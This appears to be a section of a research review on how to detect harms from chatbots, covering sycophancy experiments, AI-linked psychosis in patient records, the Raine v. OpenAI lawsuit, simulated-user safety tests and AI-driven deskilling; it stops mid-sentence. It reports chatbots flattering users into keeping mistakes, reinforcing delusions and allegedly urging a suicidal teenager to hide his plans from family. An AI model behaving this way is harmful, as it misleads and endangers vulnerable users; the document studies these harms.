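
A trial of medical advice shows why researchers have to test the person and the chatbot together. In the randomized trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them to name a likely condition and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever source they liked. Given the cases directly, the models identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time.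 People using the same models identified one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did no better than the control group on either task.

Participants often left out important details, or failed to pick out the right suggestion when the chatbot made it. A test with simulated patients did not predict these failures. Newer models may ask better questions, but a high score on a medical examination doesn't show that they do. The cases were also fictional, so participants had no real symptoms to observe and no reason to worry.

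Readers can't reliably tell good medical answers from bad ones either. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025), Shekar and colleagues showed 300 people answers from doctors and from an AI. Physicians had already graded the AI's answers for accuracy. Participants rated the inaccurate AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and said they would probably follow the inaccurate ones.

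Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, observed how people came to accept bad advice. They asked 24 students with a basic knowledge of machine learning to repair two programs, each with four planted errors. The students used a highly sycophantic chatbot for one program and a mildly sycophantic chatbot for the other. They first wrote down what they thought was wrong, which gave the chatbots misconceptions to endorse or correct. The researchers varied which chatbot came first and which program it was used for.

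On average, students achieved 49.3% of the possible improvement with the mildly sycophantic chatbot and 4.8% with the highly sycophantic one. The 4.8% gain was not distinguishable from no improvement. Only the milder chatbot significantly reduced students' confidence in mistaken beliefs, as measured by a quiz before and after each task.

In the interview afterwards, 12 of the 24 said they had noticed no difference between the chatbots. Seven described something like sycophancy, and five mentioned other differences, such as tone or formatting. Ratings of helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment did not differ significantly. Several students had noticed worse answers but blamed their own prompting. One thought he had received no alternative ideas because he had not asked open-ended questions. A user who blames himself for a worse answer won't complain about the chatbot.

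The students did, however, feel that they had improved the program more with the milder chatbot and that it had offered more alternative ideas. Specific questions about the work therefore revealed a difference that general questions about the chatbot did not. The study had only 24 people, so it could also have missed a moderate difference in the other ratings.

The performance gap is probably larger than it would be with ordinary chatbots, because one chatbot had instructions to endorse mistakes and both received a list of each student's misconceptions. Another model with access to the solutions had compiled the list, whereas an ordinary chatbot has to recognize that a user is wrong before it can correct her. Bo and colleagues also describe a student who dismissed a correct explanation from the milder chatbot and then rated that chatbot unreliable because it had contradicted him.

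### How large the shifts are and how long they last

One objection is that most of these shifts are small and wear off. Jakesch and colleagues chose a strong slant and a topic on which few people have entrenched views, so ordinary products may well influence people less. They also measured opinions within minutes of the writing task, when any effect is likely to be near its peak.

The best evidence on fading comes from open persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 of those who had discussed a policy answered, five to ten months after their conversations. The effect of the AI models had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, but people who had talked to an AI were about as likely to return as people who had talked to a human.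 The remaining AI effect is hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers during the original study.

Covert influence might fade faster, because opinions people have barely thought about tend to be less stable. It might fade more slowly, because someone who believes she reached an opinion herself has no reason to reconsider it. Nobody has followed users of a slanted assistant long enough to tell which happens.

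One conversation is also a poor model for daily use. If the policy effect decayed at a steady rate over ten months, it lost about 17% each month. At that rate, an assistant that shifted opinions by one point a month would eventually keep them nearly six points from where they would otherwise be. This assumes that repeated shifts add up, which no experiment has established. Researchers could test it by assigning regular users to a slanted or neutral assistant for several months and measuring their opinions during and after that period.

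Persuasion that fades can still have permanent consequences if the person acts on it first. Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI ask people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, which raised donations by 21 pence compared with an unrelated chat. About four and a half months later, people who had talked to the AI did not give a detectably larger share of a new bonus than people who had talked to professional fundraisers, but the charity had already received the first donations. Similarly, someone who stops taking a medicine because of a wrong answer may fall ill before she changes her mind.

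## Finding harm among users who cannot recognize or report it

The students whom a flattering chatbot misled about their code could describe the experience once researchers asked. People in a psychotic episode, children and people with dementia often can't, so interviewing them won't reveal every harm they didn't report. Investigators need another source, such as a clinician, a relative, the chat logs, or a test with an invented user.

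### Where the reporting chain breaks

People in psychosis have lost touch with reality, typically through delusions (fixed false beliefs) or hallucinations. Many also lack what psychiatrists call insight, the awareness of being ill, so they do not notice the harm, and any complaint they do make may be mistaken for a symptom. In mania, a state of extreme energy and elevated mood, a user may feel better than ever and give the chatbot a thumbs up. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes another group, people who report a "spiritual awakening" after long chatbot use. The experience can destabilize them, although nobody treats it as mental illness.

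People in a suicidal crisis are more likely to decide against reporting a harmful response than to misunderstand it. They may want privacy, fear that someone will call the police, or see no point in improving a product they don't expect to use again. If they die, only someone with access to the chats can report what happened.

Children may not know how a chatbot is supposed to behave, so they don't notice that anything is wrong. Those who do notice may fear losing their phone if they tell a parent. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents brought her to an emergency department after a week of total insomnia, confusion and bizarre behaviour. She had grandiose delusions and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents had confiscated her phone and found thousands of chatbot messages, the first from three months earlier. The chatbot had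 told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever and cold symptoms, so the chatbot may have been only part of the cause, or not a cause at all.

People with dementia or another cognitive impairment probably fail to report harm most often because they don't connect it to the chatbot. They may follow its advice and forget where it came from, and a reporting form may also be too hard for them. A relative who handles their money or medicines is more likely to notice the result, so investigators can ask carers about events such as missed doses or unexplained payments.

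People who are attached to a chatbot may recognize that it is harming them and still not report it, because they could lose the companion if they complain. A developer can change or withdraw a model overnight, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in August 2025. Users' families don't have this reason to keep quiet, and the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard has received many inquiries about chatbots and delusions since 2023, especially from relatives, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*.

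### Searching psychiatric records

Psychiatric staff write down what patients tell them, whether or not anyone has complained to a developer. Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, describes how Østergaard and his colleagues Sidse Godske Olsen and Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen searched the records of the public psychiatric service in the Central Denmark Region, which covers about 1.4 million residents. The records held more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 patients, written between September 2022 and June 2025. The researchers searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 common misspellings, which ChatGPT supplied when they asked how people mistype its name.

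The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Olsen and Reinecke-Tellefsen read the notes independently, discussed any disagreements, and judged that chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences for 38 patients. Delusions had worsened in 11. Six had worse suicidal thoughts or had asked about self-injury, and five had used a chatbot to fixate on calories, which aggravated an eating disorder. A few had worse mania, or used chatbots compulsively to relieve the intrusive thoughts of obsessive-compulsive disorder. Another 32 patients had used chatbots constructively, to understand their symptoms, talk through problems or feel less lonely, and 20 had used them for practical tasks.

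These numbers are almost certainly far too low. Staff didn't routinely ask about chatbots, so a case entered the records only if the subject came up and someone wrote it down. The search terms also favoured one brand. The 126 patients make up 0.23% of the total. If only 5% of all the patients had used a chatbot for anything in those three years, that would be 2,700 people, and the search would have found fewer than one in 20 of them. Surveys reviewed in *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* suggest that the real share was higher than 5%. Roughly 25% to 50% of respondents had used chatbots for mental health, although none of the surveys sampled psychiatric patients and some sampled only people who already used chatbots.

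Some of the patients in the 38 cases might have got worse anyway, so 38 is not a firm minimum either. We also can't conclude from 38 harmful cases and 32 constructive ones that chatbots hurt more patients than they help, because staff have more reason to record whatever seems to explain a relapse than to record that a patient found a chatbot useful. Potentially harmful entries became more common over time, but Aarhus University's *New research* quotes Østergaard as saying that greater awareness among staff probably explains part of the rise.

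Someone has to read the notes that a keyword search finds, because a mention of AI does not show that using AI harmed the patient. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* reports a search of records from December 2022 to April 2026 at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in the United States, which found 73 patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned AI. The researchers rated 28 as having "AI psychosis", most often because a chatbot had reinforced distorted ideas the patient already had. Another 17 had used AI without apparent effect. The other 28 had delusions *about* AI, with no sign that they had ever talked to an AI.

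Of the 28 patients with "AI psychosis", 60.7% were in their first psychotic episode. Such people often have no psychiatric history that would have prompted a doctor to warn them about chatbots. According to the preprint, most of the cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. This is weak evidence that GPT-4o raised the risk, since more than half of the search period also came after its release, and both chatbot use and clinicians' awareness were growing.

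Clinicians could remove much of the undercount by asking every new patient which chatbots they use, how often, and whether a chatbot has ever agreed with something other people doubted. They would still miss people who never seek treatment. They would also miss much of what patients and chatbots said to each other, because patients may mention using a chatbot without describing the conversation. *The Parallel Consultation* calls this gap missing clinical evidence.

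### Raine v. OpenAI

Chat logs can fill that gap, but usually only after someone has been seriously harmed. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents have said they learned what he had discussed with ChatGPT only when they searched his phone for an explanation after his death. They sued OpenAI that August.

*Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) summarizes the complaint, whose allegations no trial has tested. Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and within months was telling it about suicidal thoughts. According to the complaint, the chatbot presented itself as the only one who understood him and gave him information that helped him plan his death. When he wrote that he wanted his family to find a sign of his plans and stop him, it urged him to keep the sign hidden. The family says ChatGPT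 sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not (Fortune, 2025).

The complaint also describes what OpenAI's automated systems had recorded:

- They flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%.
- Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week in April 2025.
- ChatGPT's memory had stored his age and his statement that it was his "primary lifeline". By March he was using it for nearly four hours a day.
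- The last photograph he uploaded, which the complaint describes as plain evidence of his intent, scored 0% for self-harm risk.

In November 2025, OpenAI responded that the death was a tragedy but that a full reading of the chats shows ChatGPT did not cause it (Claims Journal, 2025). The company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he first used it. It also blamed his "misuse" of the product, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. PC Gamer reports that OpenAI accused the family of quoting the chats selectively and gave the court the full transcripts under seal. Outsiders therefore can't check either side's reading. The family's lawyer called the response "disturbing".

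Both sides' counts could be correct. A chatbot can recommend a helpline 100 times and also discourage a boy from telling his family. An evaluator who counts helpline referrals would give these conversations a good score, but one who looks for the worst reply would fail them. The complaint's figure of 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT has a similar weakness, because a message urging someone to call a suicide helpline also counts as a mention.

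If the complaint is accurate, OpenAI had a warning months before the parents did. The rise from two or three flags a week to more than 20 was more informative than any single message, and a developer can see it only by counting one person's flags over time. But an investigator who starts from a known death can easily find warning signs. The logs of one user who died don't show how many others had the same pattern of flags and recovered.

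The case was still at an early stage at the latest reported hearing, and the litigation could last for years. In February 2026, a San Francisco judge granted a request to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* describes the coordinated cases as arising from GPT-4o. At a hearing on 24 July, the judge began planning how they would proceed. By then there were about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026).

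### What teenagers tell their parents

Like Adam's parents, many parents know little about their children's conversations with chatbots. In an online survey of 1,000 Americans aged 12 to 21, summarized by NEJM Clinician, one in five had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Of these users, about half asked at least monthly, and 92% found the advice somewhat or very helpful. But 63% had told nobody about it, and those who had told someone had most often told a friend.

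At most 37% of these users could therefore have told a parent, and the true share is presumably much lower. If parents know only what their children tell them, a survey of parents would miss at least 63% of these users. However, the sample includes adults up to age 21, who have less reason to tell their parents.

Asking both members of a family gives a better estimate. Researchers put the same question about a specific event to a teenager and a parent, separately and in private, and then match the answers. In this invented example with 500 families, the question is whether the teenager has talked to a chatbot about feeling depressed:

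| | Parent says yes | Parent says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teenager says yes | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Teenager says no | 15 | 335 | 350 |
| Total | 75 | 425 | 500 |

If researchers compare only the totals, 150 teenagers and 75 parents who say yes, parents appear to know of half the cases. Matching each parent's answer to their teenager's shows that parents know of 60 of the 150, or 40%. In the 15 families where only the parent says yes, either the parent is mistaken or the teenager is hiding it from the researchers. Researchers usually need a parent's consent to question a minor, and families who talk openly are probably more willing to take part, so the real gap may be wider than such a survey finds.

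### Simulated patients and teenagers

Researchers can also test a chatbot by playing the vulnerable user themselves, which puts no patient or child at risk. In the simplest tests, they send single messages and grade the replies. In a March 2026 *JAMA Psychiatry* study, Elaine Shen and colleagues sent psychotic prompts to several versions of ChatGPT. Every version gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies at a rate the researchers considered unacceptable in a clinical setting, according to Psychiatric News. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, tested ChatGPT for Teens with more than 200 prompts that called for a crisis response. According to Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI, as reported in Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026), the chatbot offered no resources in 25% of cases.

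Tests that use single messages do not represent months of conversation well. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that users drift towards delusion or crisis over days or weeks, so evaluators should examine how a conversation develops. The Raine complaint accuses OpenAI of testing safety almost entirely with isolated prompts while designing GPT-4o for long conversations.

Even if a chatbot's failure rate is constant, a user is more likely to encounter a failure the longer the conversation lasts. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful reply on one turn in 200, and each turn is independent. A test with 100 single prompts has a 39% chance of finding a failure, but a user who receives 300 replies has a 78% chance of encountering at least one, since 1 − 0.995^300 ≈ 0.78. If the chatbot becomes more agreeable as the conversation goes on, later replies are riskier, and single-prompt tests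 will miss that increase.

A test over many turns might go like this:

1. Clinicians write a character, for example a 15-year-old who sleeps badly and has begun to think that a teacher is sending her coded messages. They decide what she believes at the start and how she reacts to agreement, doubt or advice to tell an adult.
2. A researcher or a second language model plays her for 100 turns or more, spread over several sessions if the chatbot has a memory.
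3. Clinicians who don't know which version of the chatbot they are reading grade every reply. They note whether it strengthened the false belief, encouraged secrecy or pointed her towards help.
4. The researchers repeat the conversation many times, because a chatbot can answer the same message differently, and run it again on each new version before release.

Such a test can show at which turn a safeguard fails, whether memory makes failure more likely, and whether an update helped. The simulated users should include some whose vulnerability is obvious from their messages, because the models that Williams and colleagues trained misbehaved mainly with susceptible users. They should also include some who only hint at their problems. A language model playing a depressed teenager tends to explain her feelings in full sentences, whereas a real teenager may make a joke, change the subject and come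 back two days later. Developers can check realism by mixing real and simulated transcripts and asking clinicians to tell them apart.

These tests don't measure how common a harm is. The number of people harmed depends on how many users are in that state, how often their conversations take that course, and how often a bad reply makes them worse. A simulation helps estimate only part of this, because the researchers chose the character and the course of the conversation. A chatbot that fails 25% of crisis prompts could give 250 bad replies a week if it receives 1,000 such messages, or 25,000 if it receives 100,000. OpenAI has estimated from its own logs how many users show signs of crisis, but combining that estimate with a test's failure rate would not give the number of people harmed, because real messages differ from test prompts and some people will ignore a bad reply.

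### Whether chatbots make people ill or ill people use chatbots

People who are already becoming ill may use chatbots more, just as lonely people may turn to them. Psychosis often begins with poor sleep and withdrawal from friends, and both leave more time for talking to a chatbot.

Imagine 100,000 adults, of whom 1,000 are developing psychosis for reasons unrelated to chatbots. Half of those 1,000 become heavy users because they can't sleep, compared with 10% of everyone else. Then 4.8% of the 10,400 heavy users are developing psychosis, but only 0.56% of the other 89,600 people are. Heavy users are more than eight times as likely to be developing psychosis, even though chatbot use caused none of the cases.

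UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a study, planned with Stanford, that will compare patients' chat logs with their psychiatric history and treatment records. Dated logs can show whether a delusion appeared first in the patient's messages or the chatbot's, and whether heavy use came before or after sleeplessness. Knowing the order would rule out some explanations, but a patient can become ill before anything shows in the logs. South London and Maudsley, a London mental health service, is using anonymized records to study which patients use chatbots and whether use appears linked to psychosis. The report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* treats the chatbot as one of several interacting factors and calls for studies that follow whole populations over time.

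Product updates offer another way to separate the two explanations. When a developer makes a model more or less agreeable, the change reaches users at about the same time, whether they are ill or well. If hospital admissions for psychosis rise among users after the change but not among similar people who use another product, illness driving people to chatbots is a less likely explanation. Researchers would need many records and the exact date of each update. A change that lasted only days, like the GPT-4o update of April 2025, would probably be too short to use.

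### People whom trials leave out

A randomized trial would settle the direction of causation, but researchers usually exclude people with severe mental illness or recent suicidal thoughts because a flattering chatbot might hurt them. People in crisis also rarely volunteer, so the results apply to people who were fairly safe to begin with.

Even without exclusions, an ordinary trial is too small to detect rare crises. If none of *n* participants has a psychotic episode, the true rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. With 1,500 participants, that upper limit is 2,000 people per million users. If the researchers excluded everyone with a history of psychosis, the limit doesn't apply to the people most likely to have an episode.

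Østergaard has proposed detailed interviews with affected patients and controlled experiments on how different chatbot behaviour changes their symptoms. It would be unethical to assign patients with schizophrenia to a chatbot designed to agree with delusions, but researchers could recruit patients who already use a chatbot and randomly assign half of them to a version with stronger safeguards, while the rest keep using their usual product. Clinicians would monitor both groups and stop the trial if either did badly. The report on drug-induced mania suggests exploring care plans that restrict chatbot access during acute psychosis. A hospital could offer such plans to randomly chosen patients and compare their relapses with those of patients who weren't offered one.

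Recruiting the people most likely to be harmed separately makes a trial much smaller, as it does for the test of ratings against outcomes. Suppose 30% of patients would relapse within a year and a safer chatbot lowers that to 20%. A trial would need about 290 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the safer chatbot lowers the yearly rate of psychosis in a general population from 0.03% to 0.02%, the trial would need about 390,000 people per group.

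Consent is the hardest part because someone in acute psychosis may be unable to give it. Researchers could enrol patients while they are well and agree with them on who may read their chats, which relative to call, and when to withdraw them from the trial.

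## Catching harms that appear long after use

*Delayed-onset harm* is damage that appears weeks to years after the use that caused it. Relatives and doctors can recognize a psychotic episode while it is happening, but by the time a delayed harm appears, neither the victim nor anyone else may connect it to the chatbot. For example, a student who has a chatbot write all his essays for two years may then be unable to write one in an examination. He will probably blame his nerves or his teachers. The chatbot may be only part of the cause if he also changed schools and stopped reading novels during those years.

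Even if the student blames the chatbot, his complaint is hard to investigate. The developer may have replaced the model several times since, so it can't repeat the conversations that harmed him. He may also have deleted those conversations, or the developer may have deleted them to protect his privacy.

### Latency and censoring

*Latency* is the time between a cause and the moment when someone can detect its effect, so it depends partly on how people look for the effect. Suppose regular chatbot use lowers a skill by 2 points a month on a 100-point test, and people notice only after losing 20 points. Nobody would complain for ten months, but a test after three months would already show an average loss of 6 points.

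*Censoring* occurs when a study ends, or a participant drops out, before the harm appears. Researchers then know only that the harm had not appeared by their last contact with that person. If researchers asked these users after six months whether their skill had declined, all of them would say no, even though each had lost 12 points.

Surveys of a fast-growing product can understate harms that take months to appear. Suppose 20% of users develop a problem after ten months, but only 30% of current users have had the product that long. A survey of all current users would find the problem in 6% of them, and the figure would rise over the next year even if the developer changed nothing. Researchers should therefore report results by length of use. They should also look for former users, since a survey of current users leaves them out.

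### How eight cancers led to diethylstilbestrol

In the 1950s and 1960s, doctors gave pregnant women diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, to prevent miscarriage, although Dieckmann and colleagues had questioned in 1953 whether it worked. In the late 1960s, doctors in Boston saw eight young women, aged 15 to 22, with clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina. "None of us had heard of it in young people," Arthur Herbst, one of the doctors, recalled in UChicago Medicine's *The DES saga*. One patient had told her doctor that her mother took DES while pregnant, according to the epidemiologist Clapp, and the doctors then asked the other patients about it.

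Herbst, Howard Ulfelder and David Poskanzer tested the suspicion in a *case-control study* published in 1971. In this design, researchers start with people who already have the harm (the cases), choose similar people who don't (the controls), and compare how many in each group had the suspected exposure earlier.

| | Mother took DES | Mother did not |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 7 | 1 |
| Controls | 0 | 32 |

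If DES had nothing to do with the cancer, the seven exposed women could have been any seven of the 40. The chance that all seven would be among the eight patients is about 1 in 2.3 million.

Following babies from birth would have been far slower. *The effects in the human of diethylstilbestrol (DES) use during pregnancy* (1987) puts the risk at about 1 in 1,000 exposed daughters, so researchers would have needed to follow about 8,000 to expect eight cases. Doctors diagnosed the cancer at ages 7 to 35, most often between 14 and 22, so a study that ended when the children turned five would have found no cases, however many children it included.

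Chatbot harms will rarely be this easy to trace. The cancer was so rare in young women that eight cases stood out, and none of the controls' mothers had taken the drug. Poor writing and loneliness are common and have many causes, so eight more cases would go unnoticed. Most of the controls in a chatbot study will also have used chatbots.

### Records of past exposure

A case-control study depends on accurate information about past exposure. Herbst (1972) obtained the pregnancy histories of 66 patients' mothers. Forty-nine had taken DES or a related drug, eight had not, and nine had taken drugs that nobody could identify. The share exposed to DES-type drugs could be anything from 74% to 88%. Chatbot users will have more trouble than these mothers did, since few could say which version of a model they were using two years ago.

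Imagine a case-control study of 100 students who failed a writing examination and 400 who passed. Sixty of those who failed had relied heavily on a chatbot, compared with 120 of those who passed. The usual measure is the *odds ratio*, which compares the odds of heavy use in the two groups:

(60 × 280) / (40 × 120) = 3.5

Now suppose the researchers have to rely on memory, and a fifth of the students in each group misremember which kind of user they were. The researchers would count 56 heavy users among those who failed and 152 among those who passed, and the odds ratio would fall to 2.1. Random errors like these make a real effect look smaller. Memory can also exaggerate an effect, because students who failed have more reason to search their past for a cause.

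Recording chatbot use as it happens avoids both problems. Each month, a developer could store a summary for each user of the model version, whether memory was on, the approximate hours of use and the main kinds of task. With the user's consent, it could keep this summary for years and delete the conversations. Researchers would also need grades from before the students started using the chatbot, because weak writers may have relied on it more from the start.

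### Endoscopists working without AI

The best-known evidence that AI can erode an existing skill comes from medicine and involves a tool that is not a chatbot. During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The doctor's *adenoma detection rate* is the share of these examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later, so researchers can use the rate as an early marker instead of waiting years for cancers to appear.

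*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The software marked possible growths on the screen and switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The study compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before AI was introduced (795 patients) and the three months after (648 patients). Detection fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

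The study did not measure what the endoscopists believed about their performance, but they could hardly have noticed the change. Each did an average of 34 examinations without AI in the second period. They would each have found an adenoma in about ten of these at the old rate and about eight at the new rate, a difference that chance could easily produce. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that they had expected only a small effect.

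The main criticism is that the study compares two periods without randomly assigning endoscopists to use AI, so anything else that changed could explain the drop. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, mentions the season and the mix of patients as possible causes. The mix did change after Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. Total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and the later patients were slightly younger. Younger people have fewer adenomas. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for differences they had not recorded.

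The results with AI make it more plausible that the patients had changed. Examinations with AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than the same doctors had found without it a few months earlier, although this difference could be chance. A pooled analysis of randomized trials had suggested that AI raises the detection rate by about 8 percentage points. Either the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, or the endoscopists' skills had declined so much that the software only partly made up for it. Budzyń and colleagues favour the second explanation, and suggest that earlier trials overstated AI's benefit because the doctors in them had also grown used to it.

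A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured skill by counting the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
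|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise from 31.9% to 39.5% was statistically significant. Both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. *Augmentation or erosion?* identified only the Polish study as direct evidence of skill loss. But in a larger Japanese study of 53 endoscopists over three years, those who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving in examinations without AI, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026).

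These results don't rule out a loss as large as the Polish one. For the experienced Norwegians, the lower end of the 95% interval for the odds ratio is 0.76, which would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Trainees also improve with practice, so the less experienced group, which did its final examinations about two years after joining the study, might have improved more without AI. A trial could avoid most of these difficulties by randomly assigning endoscopists to months with or without AI and then testing both groups unaided, but none has done this yet.

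### Students and programmers who learned less

A student who learns with AI may never acquire a skill, unlike an endoscopist who loses one she already had. Neither the student nor researchers have an earlier skill level to use for comparison, so researchers need a comparison group that learned without AI.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran such an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. The students practised mathematics with GPT Base (an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4), GPT Tutor (which gave hints instead of answers) or no AI. Practice scores were 48% higher with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor than without AI. All the students then took an exam without AI, and those who had practised with GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative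 AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that GPT Tutor's safeguards largely prevented this loss.

Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* reports that students who used AI, even the high achievers, were too optimistic about how much they had learned. If asked for a thumbs up or down after the practice session, students would probably have rated GPT Base above no AI, and a teacher who saw only the practice scores would have agreed.

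The programmers in a later trial were less deceived. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. More than half had been coding for at least seven years. All had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and a randomly chosen half could also use a GPT-4o-based assistant that could write the whole solution. Afterwards, everyone took a 14-question quiz without AI.

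The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, which develops Claude and employs Tamkin. The gap given in the paper is slightly smaller, at 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The effect size was 0.74, and the gap was widest on questions about finding errors. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. Shen and Tamkin think the others learned more because they ran into more errors, a median of three compared with one, and had to resolve them alone.

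Programmers in the AI group also said they had learned less, and some called themselves lazy or mentioned gaps in their understanding. However, they answered the survey after the quiz, which may have shown them the gaps. Programmers don't normally take a quiz after a day's work, so they might not notice such gaps. Both groups said they had enjoyed the tasks, so a question about satisfaction would have missed the difference in learning.

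Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. The four who handed over all the coding averaged 39%, while the seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%. But these groups are tiny, and because participants chose their own approach, the second group may have been more curious to begin with.

Both experiments measured learning soon after practice, and the programmers took their quiz within minutes. A student might catch up when he revises for the next exam, or fall further behind because the next topic builds on this one. FutureEd describes *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a June 2026 working paper that has not yet been peer-reviewed, as further evidence that students are skipping the thinking that produces learning. Anthropic says its own trial did not settle whether an immediate quiz predicts long-term skill.

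### Whether a lost skill matters if the tool stays

Losing a skill may not be harmful. Few people regret, for example, that they can no longer do long division quickly. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the change in endoscopists' skills "skill reallocation". An endoscopist who leaves spotting growths to software may spend more attention on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about each growth. Van de Sande and colleagues don't consider this harmful as long as hospitals preserve the skills people need when the software is missing, faulty or wrong. The Polish researchers replied that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

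How often the tool is available affects the answer. If a person scored U₀ without the tool before using it, scores U₁ without it now and scores A with it, she does at least as well as before when the share of her work done with the tool is at least

(U₀ − U₁) / (A − U₁)

Suppose someone used to score 70 and now scores 50 without the tool and 80 with it. The threshold is 20/30, so she needs the tool for two-thirds of her work to average 70 again. The Polish percentages give a threshold of 6.0/2.9, which is more than 1, so on those figures even using the tool all the time would not restore the old detection rate. This calculation shares the study's weakness of treating the earlier and later patients as alike.

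Evidence on cancers, by contrast, suggests that AI helps patients. A national American study, presented at a conference and summarized by HMP Global Learning Network, compared similar patients from before and after AI came into use. Bowel cancer appeared between 6 and 36 months after a colonoscopy in 0.21% of the earlier patients and 0.11% of the later ones. Other aspects of care may also have improved, and the comparison is fair only if both groups were followed for equally long. But if AI caused much of that reduction, most patients would accept a doctor who performs somewhat worse when working without it.

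The calculator argument is weaker for programmers and students. A programmer most needs to understand code when the assistant has made a mistake, and having the assistant at hand doesn't help her recognize the mistake. The student can't use the chatbot in his examination. He also loses the ability to judge whether an essay it writes for him is any good, and changing the examination, though it may be right for some subjects, wouldn't fix that.

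### Testing people without the tool

Researchers need to measure performance with and without the tool separately, because a combined average can stay level while one rises and the other falls. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure both and schedule regular practice with the AI switched off. The Polish centres were able to measure unaided detection during ordinary work because their software was already off on some days. A company could similarly measure programmers' unaided work on days when their coding assistant is off.

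A fair test of how AI affects learning gives the same task under the same conditions to people who practised with the tool and people who practised without it. Comparing students' homework with their exam results is not enough. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that students may score much higher on assignments where they can use AI than in supervised exams, but the two also differ in format, timing and stakes.

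Researchers also have to make sure that people told to work without AI do so. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of participants in the no-AI condition used AI anyway. After stricter warnings in a second pilot, about 25% still did. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Cheating on the practice task makes the two groups more alike, and cheating on the final test hides what people failed to learn, so both make a real loss look smaller.

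Researchers can test people while they are still using the tool, as in Poland, to see how they would cope if it failed tomorrow, or after they have given it up, as in Norway, to see whether the loss lasts. Those who can do both should test people on the first day without the tool and again after a month of unaided practice.

### Choosing the length of follow-up

The suspected mechanism should determine how long a study lasts. Almost all the DES cancers appeared after puberty, so a researcher who suspected a hormonal cause would have planned to follow the daughters at least that far. For AI tools, these are reasonable starting points, though nobody has established the right intervals:

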